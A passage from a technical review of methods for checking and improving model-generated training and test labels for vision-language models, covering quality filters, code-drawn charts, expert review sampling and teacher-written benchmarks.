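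ChartQA and MMStar account for about 62% of the gain from filtering, and the other 13 benchmarks rose by 3.2 points on average. MMStar questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25. The student's score of 14.0 suggests that it often failed to give a usable letter. On MMStar, the filter may have fixed a problem with the form of the answers, much as Yang and colleagues got most of their filter's benefit on geometry by dropping unfinished solutions.

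The ChartQA result is better evidence that accuracy mattered. Filtering cut charts from 60% of the samples to 49%, so the student trained on fewer of them, yet its score more than doubled.

Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, worked with aerial and satellite images and used a graded score instead of a yes/no verdict. Three models captioned each image, and GPT-4o rated the captions for accuracy, completeness, conciseness, objectivity and spatial clarity. The caption with the highest average rating became the preferred one. People agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 926 of 1,000 pairs.

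A 7-billion-parameter model called ScoreRS then learned to give each image and text a score $s$. For a preferred text with score $s^+$ and a rejected one with score $s^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^+-s^-)}}.$$

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred text scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Later training added preferences between answers to questions. Accuracy was only one of the five qualities in the caption ratings, so a correct but wordy caption could be rated below a slightly less accurate one.

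Muhtar and colleagues used the scores to select training data for Qwen2-VL-7B. They trained it first on captions written by Gemini Flash, then on instructions drawn mostly from existing benchmark datasets. For comparison, they selected sets of the same size with a version of CLIP, an older model that measures how closely a text matches an image.

| Captions kept | Instructions kept | Selected by | Classification | Question answering | Locating objects | General knowledge |
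|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | No filter | 79.1 | 74.5 | 53.3 | 65.2 |
| 30% | All | CLIP | 77.3 | 75.2 | 54.6 | 65.5 |
| 30% | All | ScoreRS | 80.0 | 77.2 | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| 30% | 30% | ScoreRS | 77.6 | 78.3 | 54.2 | 66.2 |
| 30% | 60% | CLIP | 79.5 | 82.0 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| 30% | 60% | ScoreRS | 83.2 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |

The best results came from keeping 30% of the model-written captions and 60% of the instructions. Keeping only 30% of the instructions lowered classification accuracy, which Muhtar and colleagues attribute to the instructions having come from standard datasets.

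The choice of rating model made more difference in classification than in question answering. In question answering, training on the best ScoreRS selection beat training on the full data by 8.4 points, and training on a CLIP selection of the same size beat it by 7.5. About four-fifths of the 8.4-point gain came from two of the five tests, one on whether an object is present in a low-resolution image and one on whether an area is rural or urban. A change in the mix of training questions could produce that pattern even if the label error rate stayed the same. In classification, ScoreRS added 4.1 points and CLIP added 0.3, so the ratings themselves probably mattered there.

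A rating model can be smaller still. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 5,000 human-reviewed quality scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used it to score 20,000 captions from the web and kept the roughly 3,500 that scored at least 9 out of 10. A captioning model trained on those beat one trained on all 20,000 in 59.4% of 500 comparisons.

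Gemini also judged those comparisons, so the result may partly reflect that the filter had learned which captions Gemini rates highly. Toibazar and colleagues also drew a random set of 3,500 captions, which matched their images less closely and read less fluently than the filtered ones. But they didn't train a captioner on the random set, so the effect of training on fewer captions remains unknown.

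### Filters that didn't help

The largest negative result comes from *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), which merged more than 200 public sources into a dataset of 24 million samples. Two open 32-billion-parameter models rated every question-answer pair from 1 to 5 on four axes.

| Axis | What the judge rates | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Question and answer | The answer addresses the question |
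| Formatting | Question and answer | The text is clean and readable |
| Visual dependency | Question | The question can't be answered without the image |
| Image-question correspondence | Image and question | The image contains what the question needs |

None of these axes measures whether the answer is correct for the image. The relevance prompt includes the words "accurate, relevant information", but that judge doesn't receive the image. The false answer about the tomato leaf, "No, the spots are an even brown", could score 5 for relevance and formatting, and its question could score 5 on the other two axes.

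Wiedmann and colleagues trained a 460-million-parameter student on samples rated above various thresholds and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. Raising the threshold on a single rating axis generally didn't improve the average over training on everything. Keeping only samples that passed on all four axes also gave a worse result than using the full dataset. They conclude that keeping the data broad worked better than aggressive filtering, but they limit the negative finding to their own ratings and note that other researchers report gains from more targeted selection.

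The distribution of scores may explain this result. On formatting, 97.2% of the pairs scored 4 or 5, so a moderate threshold removes almost nothing. Chart questions tend to score high on image-question correspondence and lower on visual dependency, while captions and general questions do the reverse. A filter that requires high scores on both will therefore discard many examples of all these types, as well as many maths questions, which score lower on all four axes. Such a filter selects more by subject than by quality, but the 11 benchmarks cover many subjects.

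In a text-only experiment, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) tested a filter that removes only correct answers. For *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, they had teacher models write out their reasoning on 15 tasks, such as sorting words and closing brackets, and kept only solutions with the correct final answer. They then applied a second filter from earlier research, which keeps a question only if both teachers in a pair answered it correctly. The table shows the average accuracy of student models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

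| Teacher | Paired with | Examples before | Examples after | Data lost | Change in students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | 1,769 | 1,684 | 4.8% | −1.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1,928 | 1,684 | 12.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 1,919 | 1,790 | 6.7% | −3.2 points |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,924 | 1,790 | 7.0% | −3.0 points |

Accuracy fell for all four teachers, roughly in line with the data lost. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. But the second filter removes exactly the questions that one of the teachers got wrong, and these are probably harder than average. It removed 46 of the 72-billion-parameter teacher's 90 examples on the bracket task, but only 1 of 147 on the easiest version of a logic task. Deleting 5% of the examples at random probably wouldn't lower accuracy by nearly two points,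 so the loss of hard questions probably explains some of the drop. Most of the results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

A team that keeps an image label only when several models agree on it takes the same risk.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the filters measured. Guo and colleagues' judge compared the answer with the image, and ScoreRS partly did. The FineVision ratings didn't include this comparison, and the two-teacher rule could remove only correct answers.

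Filtering should also help more when the starting data contains more errors. If the judge was right to reject nearly half of the chart answers, that data was in the range where Gou and colleagues' student models lost the most, and removing errors should help a great deal. At a 10% error rate, which hardly affected those models' average score, filtering can help only a little and can easily do more harm by discarding good examples. In the remote sensing study, the benchmark instructions could be filtered only lightly without hurting the trained model, which fits this pattern.

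Large curation projects make the effect of filtering harder to isolate because they change several things at once. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, started with about 10 million single-image samples from the finished MAmmoTH-VL dataset, then removed duplicates, changed the mixture, filtered for quality and added synthetic data. A 2-billion-parameter student trained on the result scored 11.7 points higher on average over 20 benchmarks than one trained on the same number of tokens of the original data.

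That is a large gain on data that had already been filtered, but about 58% of it came from four tests of locating objects in images. The curators had generated synthetic data for selected skills, so new examples may explain more of this gain than the removal of bad ones. The average rose by 7.2 points on the nine benchmarks they hadn't used to design the data. The comparison doesn't show how much of either gain came from the filter. The team says it tuned its filters to keep rare but useful examples instead of just maximising average quality, which is consistent with the FineVision result.

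### A comparison that would isolate correctness

Even a filter that does check answers changes the share of correct labels along with the difficulty, variety and number of questions. Suppose the tomato team has 8,000 easy questions with 5% of the labels wrong, and 2,000 hard ones with 30% wrong. Its judge rejects 70% of the wrong answers, but also 5% of the correct answers to easy questions and 30% of the correct answers to hard ones, because the questions that are hard for the teacher are also hard for the judge.

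The judge keeps 8,500 answers. To find out why a student trained on them does better or worse, the team could train the same student on each of these sets:

| Training set | Size | Hard questions | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Random part of the unfiltered data | 8,500 | 20% | 10% |
| Unfiltered data with the filtered set's share of hard questions | 8,500 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
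| Filtered data | 8,500 | 13.6% | 3.5% |

The difference between the first two students measures the effect of quantity. The difference between the last two measures the effect of correctness, since their sets have the same size and difficulty. The team should also give those two sets the same mix of crops, diseases and question types, so that variety doesn't differ. The middle two sets differ mainly in difficulty, but the error rate also falls slightly because hard questions have more wrong labels.

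Guo and colleagues compared the equivalent of the second and fourth rows, so their gain combines the effect of correctness with the effect of the change in difficulty and subject. Toibazar and colleagues compared the first and fourth rows, as did Muhtar and colleagues, whose CLIP selections also allow a comparison between datasets of equal size.

The team needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the labels, such as how much the untrained student's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. This will miss questions that the student consistently gets wrong, so the matching can only be approximate. The student's disagreement with the teacher wouldn't work because it also picks out wrong labels, as Qi and Wang found. If the team has the resources to correct the wrong labels, it could avoid the need for matching by training on the same questions twice, once with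 the original answers and once with the corrected ones.

Each set also needs several training runs, because scores vary between runs. In the DatologyAI team's tests, scores for a single skill had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs on the original data, which is larger than many of the differences between filters. Repeating runs is practical for a small student. At the speed Chen and colleagues estimated for a 2.7-billion-parameter model, one pass over 8,500 examples takes less than four minutes on eight GPUs, so five runs of three passes on each of the four sets would take about four hours.

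## Building answers from known facts and using a little expert review

Filters remove some wrong answers after the teacher has written them. A team can also prevent many errors by starting from a fact it already knows, such as the disease on a leaf, and building the question and answer around it. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Starting point | Errors it prevents | Errors it can let in |
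|---|---|---|
| The code that drew a chart | Misread numbers and words | Wrong arithmetic; details that are unreadable in the finished image |
| A class label and fixed answer templates | Wrong diagnoses, if the label is right; made-up treatments | Typical symptoms that this leaf doesn't have |
| A class label and the teacher's own explanation | Wrong diagnoses, if the label is right | Invented visual detail; reasoning that only justifies the answer |
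| A chosen answer and an image generated to fit it | Misreadings of the image by the teacher | Unrealistic images; mismatches that a check misses |

### Charts drawn from code

The code for a bar chart contains every value in it, so a model can write questions about the chart without seeing the image. *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes CoSyn, a system built on this idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes up data on a topic and writes code that turns it into an image. GPT-4o-mini then writes questions, explanations and short answers from the code alone. The resulting dataset has 2.7 million training examples and 400,000 images, including charts, documents, tables and sheet music.

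A model given the code for the earlier chart about support for NATO would have had both misread numbers as text. It could still have averaged them incorrectly, or written a question about a label that another label covers in the finished image.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on about a million images from existing datasets, none from the datasets used for testing, and it scored an average of 14.1 points below GPT-4V. A student trained on only the 400,000 CoSyn images roughly matched GPT-4V. They also tried adding CoSyn data to the benchmarks' own training sets and the million other images. This raised accuracy on ChartQA's human-written questions from 70.4% to 79.1%, but only from 92.2% to 93.4% on its machine-written questions. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of correct answers, because CoSyn also added new kinds of image and step-by-step explanations.

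Pointing tasks allow a more direct comparison with human labels. A language model edited the code to draw a dot on the target, such as a checkout button, and the dot's position gave the target's exact coordinates. A student trained on 65,000 of these images clicked the right place in 68.0% of tasks on ScreenSpot, a screenshot test. A student trained on 155,000 images annotated by people scored 68.5%, and one trained on both sets scored 74.9%.

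Skills learned from drawn images can also transfer to photographs. Yang and colleagues generated 7,000 examples about nutrition labels and fine-tuned a student on them. On 100 questions about photographs of nutrition labels, the student beat most of the open models they tested, some of which had trained on millions of images. They caution that synthetic images may not capture the full complexity of real ones.

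### Diagnoses turned into answers

A photograph of a leaf has no underlying code to take answers from, but it may come with a disease label. In *PlantExpertVQA*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2025) combined 45 public collections whose folder names give the crop and its condition. They also wrote 203 reference cards, one for each pairing of crop and condition, with symptoms, lookalikes and treatments taken from the plant-disease literature. A script, rather than a language model, wrote the questions and answers by filling in templates from the cards, which avoided the risk of a model inventing treatments.

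The cards describe each disease in general, though, and the script doesn't examine the photograph. To add variety, Sakib and colleagues replaced short answers about late blight with random choices from a pool that includes "The large, dark, water-soaked lesions are a key sign of Late Blight." A leaf with a few small spots could get that answer, and a student model trained on it would learn to repeat textbook symptoms.

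Training Qwen3-VL-2B on 2,337 of the pairs raised its ROUGE-L score from 14.5 to 61.7 out of 100. ROUGE-L measures the word sequences an answer shares with a reference, so much of this gain could come from learning the templates' wording. On questions about the crop's name, the score rose from 39.7 to 57.6.

Many specialist projects instead give the teacher the image and the correct label and have it write the explanation. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with doctors' explanations of brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. Three doctors drew boxes around the relevant regions in 12,000 images, described them and graded any damage. The dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work, or roughly ten minutes per image. GPT-4.1 received the image and the correct diagnosis and produced its own boxes and explanations.

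The only abnormality the doctors noted on one scan was a widened fissure, but GPT-4.1 described a lesion pressing on the surrounding brain tissue. Someone checking only the diagnosis would have accepted this explanation.

Students trained on the doctors' explanations diagnosed 4 to 5 points more accurately than students trained on GPT-4.1's. The difference was larger for finding the relevant region. Le-Duc and colleagues measured how much the student's and doctors' boxes overlapped, as a percentage of the total area they covered. For ExGra-Med, a medical model, the overlap was 25.3% after training on the doctors' work and 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's.

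GPT-4.1's explanations still seem to have been better than training on the diagnosis alone. The doctors' explanations raised the accuracy of three medical models by 9 to 14 points over diagnosis-only training, and by less than that over training on GPT-4.1's explanations. But the test images came from only nine patients, so a few unusual patients could account for a difference of 4 or 5 points.

### Explanations written backwards

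An explanation that reaches the correct answer can still be harmful training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to the same 935 maths problems. The prompt for one set contained only the problem, while the prompt for the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only solutions with the correct final answer, then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set in the same way.

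| Test | Trained with the answer hidden | Trained with the answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6% | 40.2% |

The programming row comes from separate students, trained on solutions to 379 programming problems. All figures are averages over three training runs.

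Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on solutions written with the answer shown damaged a skill it already had. Every solution in both sets had passed a filter for correct answers, so such a filter couldn't have prevented the damage.

The damage seems to come from solutions that work backwards from the answer. When the model could see the answer, it appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of solutions, compared with 27% when the model couldn't see it. Lee and colleagues split the answer-shown solutions on this basis. A student trained on the early-answer solutions scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Deleting only the line where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text, raised the first student's score to 88.8%. Length wasn't the cause, since a student trained on answer-hidden solutions cut to match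 the length of the others still scored 95.0%.

The instruction affected the student's score more than showing the answer in the prompt did. The student scored 90.7% when the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first and reveal it only at the end. It scored 93.7% and 94.3% with two instructions that were more neutral.

A common compromise is to show the model the answer only when it fails to solve a problem unaided. In one test, adding solutions produced this way to the training set lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%.

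The harm also varied by model, with losses ranging from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models that trained on their own solutions. The loss correlated strongly (0.96) with how much more often each model stated the answer early when it could see the answer. A team could measure this difference on a small sample before training.

These results may carry over only partly to images. Naming a leaf disease is closer to the multiple-choice tests, which showed no clear loss, than to a long derivation. Estimating how much of the leaf is diseased takes more steps and may be at greater risk of a loss. Hiding the answer from the teacher isn't always practical. A teacher that usually gets the task wrong, as GPT-4.1 did with concrete aggregate, would produce few usable explanations.

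The tomato team could ask the teacher to describe the leaf before giving it the disease label, and then to explain the diagnosis using only that description. The label couldn't then influence the description, but the teacher might still guess the disease and describe its typical symptoms instead of what the image shows.

### Pictures made to fit the answer

A team can also choose the answer first and generate a picture to match. In *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 writes a question, a short answer and a detailed image prompt that includes the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image draws the picture. A language model then combines the question and answer into a statement, such as "The sailboat's bow is pointing left", and Gemini 3 Pro decides whether the picture matches it. If the picture doesn't match, the pipeline can edit it or try again, and it discards the example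 after a limited number of failed attempts.

The researchers checked 140 generated images by hand and found 31 that were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, rejected 30 of those, along with 10 of the 109 correct images. One of the 100 images it kept was wrong (the sailboat pointed right), which gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 5.4% for the error rate among kept images.

This check is probably easier than checking a frontier model's answer about a photograph. The intended answer doesn't depend on any model's interpretation of the picture, and there is no particular reason to expect a judge to repeat the image generator's drawing mistakes. Each example also has only one short answer, so a stray object in the background does little harm.

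Zhou and colleagues made 10,000 examples covering ten skills, such as judging depth and direction. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on them raised its score from 66.0 to 76.5 on CV-Bench-3D, which tests depth and distance, and from 65.0 to 66.9 on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of real scenes.

Checking the pictures explains only a small part of the benefit. In a test with 1,000 examples of one skill, students trained on checked examples scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher on five benchmarks than students trained on unchecked ones. The method also worked when it used an open image generator and the untrained Qwen student served as the judge, reaching 75.2 on CV-Bench-3D.

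In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro caption photographs and a language model write questions and answers from the captions. They trained one student on the photographs and another on pictures generated from the captions, with the same questions and answers. The student trained on generated pictures scored higher on all five reported benchmarks, including by 2.6 points on CV-Bench-3D. This may be because a generated picture tends to match its caption even where the caption was wrong about the photograph.

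For the tomato team, the main danger is that an image generator draws early blight inaccurately. If it puts rings on the wrong disease and the judge makes the same mistake, the label will match the picture but teach the student a false symptom. The method is safer for general skills, such as telling left from right, than for diagnosis.

### Where an expert's time helps most

Sakib and colleagues had botanists review their template-based answers in two phases. In the first, the botanists browsed the dataset on a website and noticed that many answers to hypothetical questions didn't fit. For example, a question about how a plant would look if healthy might have the answer "The diagnosis is Tomato Yellow Leaf Curl Virus." These answers came from a few fallback templates, so a script could find all 94,500. The script rewrote 34,300 and deleted 60,200.

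In the second phase, a program flagged 118,600 of the remaining 905,182 pairs for having few distinct words, vague wording or an answer that seemed unrelated to the question. The botanists read a random 2,837 of the flagged pairs and discarded 91, or 3.2%. At that rate, they would have discarded about 3,800 if they had read every flagged pair, but the team removed only the 91. A later step deleted 139,905 pairs to reduce an excess of "no" answers, leaving a final total of 765,186.

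Sakib and colleagues take the low discard rate as a sign that the dataset was ready to use, and they call all the pairs "expert-verified". The second phase gives limited support for this because it included none of the 786,582 unflagged pairs, and the flags measured wording instead of accuracy. A fluent answer describing lesions that the leaf doesn't have would probably not trigger a flag.

Checking flagged labels removes more errors per hour than checking a random sample, but the random sample lets the team estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. Suppose the tomato team has 10,000 labels, 600 of them wrong. A panel of judges flags 1,000 labels, including 300 of the wrong ones, and a plant pathologist has time to check 500.

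| Labels the pathologist checks | Errors found, on average | Estimated error rate for the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 30 | 6%, give or take 2 points |
| 500 flagged | 150 | None; 30% of the checked labels are wrong |
| 250 flagged and 250 unflagged | 83 | 6%, give or take 2 points |

If the team reported the 30% from the second row as its error rate, it would overstate the true rate by a factor of five. The third row avoids this by weighting the two samples,

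$$\hat p = w\,\hat p_F + (1-w)\,\hat p_U,$$

where $w$ is the share of labels that the judges flagged, and $\hat p_F$ and $\hat p_U$ are the error rates in the flagged and unflagged samples. Here, that is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3.3% = 6%. In this example, the mixed sample is about as precise as the random one and finds nearly three times as many errors. Scarinci and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they oversampled product labels on which their judges had split.

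Expert review helps most when errors follow a pattern, as they did in the fallback answers. If the pathologist finds that several leaves with ragged holes have labels naming insects that aren't in the image, the team can search for all leaves with such holes and correct or remove their insect labels. Checking a random sample of unflagged labels is particularly useful for finding these patterns, because it can reveal mistakes that both the teacher and the judges make.

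### Paying people to describe the pictures

Some builders avoid using a closed model's descriptions of images. For *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) collected descriptions of 712,000 images from people without special training. Typed captions tend to be short, so the annotators spoke about each image for at least 60 seconds, and later 90. Software transcribed the recordings, and a text-only model edited the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. The recordings also served as proof that nobody had pasted in a model's description.

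This took 1.3 million recordings, or more than 21,000 hours of speech. To collect question-answer pairs, Deitke and colleagues had people write the questions. A text-only model then drafted the answers from a caption and any text that software had read in the image. The person accepted the draft or explained what was wrong with it until the answer was satisfactory. This produced 162,000 pairs.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to video. People narrated 104,000 videos and wrote the questions for 140,000 question-answer pairs. No closed vision model described the videos, but the original Molmo added visual details to the narrated captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers from captions written by an early version of Molmo2. An annotator, like an auditor, may accept a plausible error in such a draft.

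The largest Molmo model ranked second to GPT-4o in a 2024 human preference test, and Molmo2 scored 35.5% on a video counting test, compared with 29.6% for Qwen3-VL. These results show that a builder can train a competitive model without a closed model's descriptions of the images. They don't measure the benefit of using human descriptions instead, because the models differ from their rivals in more than their training data.

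A specialist team could do the same on a smaller scale. A plant pathologist could describe 1,000 tomato leaves aloud in 25 hours, at 90 seconds each, and a text-only model could turn the transcripts into questions and answers. Deitke and colleagues made 214,000 question-and-answer pairs from their captions this way. The approach has less of a track record in specialist fields, though, and Clark and colleagues discouraged their annotators from asking questions that required expert knowledge.

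## Test sets written by the same teacher

Many teams hold out some of the teacher's question-answer pairs and test the student on them. If nobody has checked those pairs, the score measures how often the student agrees with the teacher, and a mistake the student learned from the teacher counts as correct.

In the example of the leaves with ragged holes, the student wrongly reported an insect on 1,250 of 10,000 photographs, and the teacher had made the same mistake on 1,000 of those. The student's true accuracy is 87.5%, but on a new test set with the same pattern of errors, it would match 97.5% of the teacher's labels. A student that made no mistakes would match only 90%, so a team that compared the two scores would choose the worse student.

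### What a score of 92% can mean

Suppose the teacher is right on 90% of the test items and the student agrees with it on 92%. The student's true accuracy depends on where the other 8% fall. If the teacher was right on all of them, the student's accuracy is 90 − 8 = 82%. If the teacher was wrong on all of them and the student was right, it is 90 + 8 = 98%. In general,

$$|A - a| \le 1 - s,$$

where $A$ is the student's true accuracy, $a$ is the teacher's, and $s$ is how often they agree. If the student agreed with this teacher 99% of the time, its accuracy would have to be between 89% and 91%. A score near 100% therefore means that the student is about as accurate as the teacher, however good or bad that is.

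Only 90% of the teacher's labels are correct, so a student that scores 92% must have repeated the teacher's wrong answer on at least 2% of the items.

### What a few hundred checked items add

To narrow the range, the tomato team could have a plant pathologist answer 400 randomly chosen yes/no test questions without seeing either model's answers. The results might look like this:

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
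|---|---|---|
| Student right | 341 | 13 |
| Student wrong | 19 | 27 |

The teacher is right on 360 of the 400 items (90%), and the two models agree on 368 (92%), as before. The student is right on 354 (88.5%), with a 95% interval of 85% to 91%. Checking all 400 items at two minutes each takes about 13 hours and narrows the range for the student's accuracy from 16 points to about 6. Checking only 100 items would leave a range of about 13 points.

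The table also shows that 27 of the student's 46 mistakes would count as correct if scored against the teacher's labels. The pathologist would have missed all 27 by checking only the 32 items on which the models disagree. Those 32 items are enough to show that the student is slightly less accurate than the teacher in this sample, but not how accurate either one is.

Researchers who use language models as judges face a similar problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. Its method builds the judge's error rates into the accuracy estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates those rates on a small human-labelled sample. For a test set with imperfect labels, the simplest correction of this kind is

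$$A = \frac{s - f}{t - f},$$

where $t$ is the share of the student's correct answers that the labels mark as correct, and $f$ is the share of its wrong answers that they mark as correct. Here $t$ is 341/354, or 96%, and $f$ is 27/46, or 59%, which again gives an accuracy of 88.5%.

The correction lets a team use its whole test set, but it adds little precision when $f$ is this high, because a match with the teacher's label is then weak evidence that the answer is right. The team would also have to measure $f$ again for each student. A model never trained on this teacher's answers would probably share fewer of the teacher's mistakes, so comparing its answers with the same labels would reveal more of its errors.

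### A medical benchmark with wrong answers

The best-documented case of a flawed model-assisted test set is MedCalc-Bench, a text benchmark in which a model reads a patient's case notes and calculates a medical score or measurement. To produce the reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values from the notes and scripts did the calculations.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review each of the clinical benchmark's 1,047 test labels five times. At least four of the five reviews flagged a likely error in 279 labels (27%). In one case, GPT-4 had entered a patient's haemoglobin value as albumin, which the notes didn't report. In another, a script made the systematic error of counting one component of a coma score twice.

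Gemini then recalculated the answers without seeing the original labels. Ye and colleagues chose 50 items on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly, and physicians worked out their own answers to them. Their answers agreed with 20% of the original labels and 74% of the recalculated ones. Because of how the items were chosen, these figures don't describe the whole test set. Only one physician answered each item, and some of the notes allowed more than one reasonable answer.

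The wrong labels made four frontier models from early 2026 look worse than they were. The models scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original labels than against the corrected ones. A student trained on labels from the same source could instead gain points by learning to reproduce the errors.

To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones.

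| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 items with recalculated labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' items before training, so even the flawed labels helped. The comparison on 887 items is partly circular, because Gemini produced both the test labels and the training labels of the student that did better. The physicians' answers avoid this problem. However, their 50 items are the ones where the choice of labels should matter most, and the 13.5-point gap is only about seven questions. On three other medical test sets, the student trained on recalculated labels was ahead by about one point. The recalculated labels did help, but probably by less than 13.5 points across ordinary cases.

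### Looking for bad items in vision benchmarks

Test sets that are bought or borrowed can also contain wrong labels. For *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), the DatologyAI team cleaned 33 vision datasets to make the DatBench benchmark. They ran 27 models with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters and collected the items that every model got wrong. They then gave GPT-5.2 the image, question and official answer for each of these items, and removed the item if GPT-5.2 judged that the question was ambiguous, the answer was wrong or the image resolution was too low.

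| Dataset | Items | Every model failed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 (2.3%) | 36 (1.4%) |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 (35.6%) | 335 (17.2%) |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions) | 1,730 | 855 (49.4%) | 420 (24.3%) |
| MME-RealWorld (video monitoring) | 2,694 | 1,555 (57.7%) | 1,342 (49.8%) |

Removal rates ranged from 0.0% to 49.8%, but they aren't label error rates. GPT-5.2 marked the official answer wrong for 190 ChartQAPro items, or 9.8% of the dataset. It was also prompted to reject an answer when in doubt, so it may have removed valid hard questions. ChartQAPro is much harder than ChartQA, so GPT-5.2 judged far more of its items. Of the items it judged, it removed 48% of those from ChartQAPro and 63% of those from ChartQA.

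The method also misses any wrong label that even one of the 27 models matches. If each model had an independent 5% chance of giving the same wrong answer as the label, only a quarter of the wrong labels would reach the judge. If the tomato team used the method on a test set written by its teacher and included the student among the tested models, the method would miss exactly the mistakes the student had learned. The judge is also a model, so it may accept errors it shares with the teacher.

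As another check, DatologyAI ran the same models without the images, and at least one still correctly answered over 70% of the questions in VQA-v2, a widely used set of questions about photographs. A team could easily give its student the test questions without the images to see how much of the student's score comes from habits in the teacher's wording.

### The same student on two kinds of test

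A more direct test for inflated scores is to give a student both teacher-written and expert-written questions. Li, He and colleagues (2025) did this with specialist students in *MicroVQA++*, which is a rare example. They had a vision-language model write multiple-choice questions about microscope images, using the captions from published papers. They trained students on 20,000 of these questions and tested them on 6,000 others, which people had screened for significant errors. They also tested the students on *MicroVQA* (2025), which has 1,042 questions written by biology researchers and converted to multiple choice.

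| Student | Expert-written: before / after | Model-written: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 46.6% / 59.4% | 40.7% / 41.3% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 43.0% / 53.7% | 33.5% / 45.3% |

If training had mainly taught the students to agree with the question writer, their scores should have risen more on the model-written test than on the expert-written one. LLaVA-Med gained about 11 or 12 points on both, while InternVL gained 12.8 on the expert-written test and only 0.6 on the model-written one. Li and colleagues attribute InternVL's small gain to deliberately keeping the overlap between their training and test questions low, but this doesn't explain why LLaVA-Med improved so much on the same test. The published averages on the model-written test don't quite match the scores by question type, so differences of a point or two mean little.

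Scores may be lower on the model-written test because its questions are harder. GPT-4o-mini, which had no training on this dataset, also scored lower there (37.3% against 46.2%). The lower scores therefore don't show that the test's labels are worse.

This is encouraging, but the answers came from scientists' captions and people screened the test, so its labels are probably better than an unchecked teacher's. Some of the gain on the expert-written test may come from training on multiple-choice questions. When Li and colleagues trained on free-form answers instead, the score on that test was 42.4%, below InternVL's score before training.

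General models show the opposite pattern in *DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025), a study of pupils' handwritten maths. Schoolteachers described 2,030 images and wrote questions about them, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more questions from the descriptions. People then judged a sample of the tested models' answers.

| Model | Model-written questions | Schoolteachers' questions |
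|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 35.5% | 12.7% |

Each score is based on only about 60 answers, but all four models scored 19 to 31 points higher on the model-written questions. The models came out in the same order on both sets, so the easier questions were still useful for ranking them.

Much of the gap seems to come from the choice of questions. About 15% of the model-written questions asked about things like the type of paper, which the schoolteachers hardly ever asked about. Of the schoolteachers' questions, 23% were about whether the pupil's work was correct, compared with under 2% of the model-written ones. On questions of that type, a model judge gave GPT-4o similar scores on both sets (52.5% on the model-written set and 55.9% on the schoolteachers'). A test can therefore overstate a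 model's ability, even if every label is right, because it leaves out the questions that matter to users.

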